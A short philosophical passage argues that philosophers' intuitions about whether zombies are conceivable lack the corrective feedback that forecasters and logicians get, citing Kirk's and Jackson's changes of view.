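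Settled views can still be wrong, and it is unclear how philosophers could have become good at judging whether zombies are conceivable. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained, and logicians can check a proof. A philosopher who is wrong about whether zombies are conceivable will never meet a case that shows the mistake. Kirk changed his mind about zombies and Jackson about Mary, but each did so because of an argument or a wider view of the world, and people who kept the original intuitions think both were wrong to do so.
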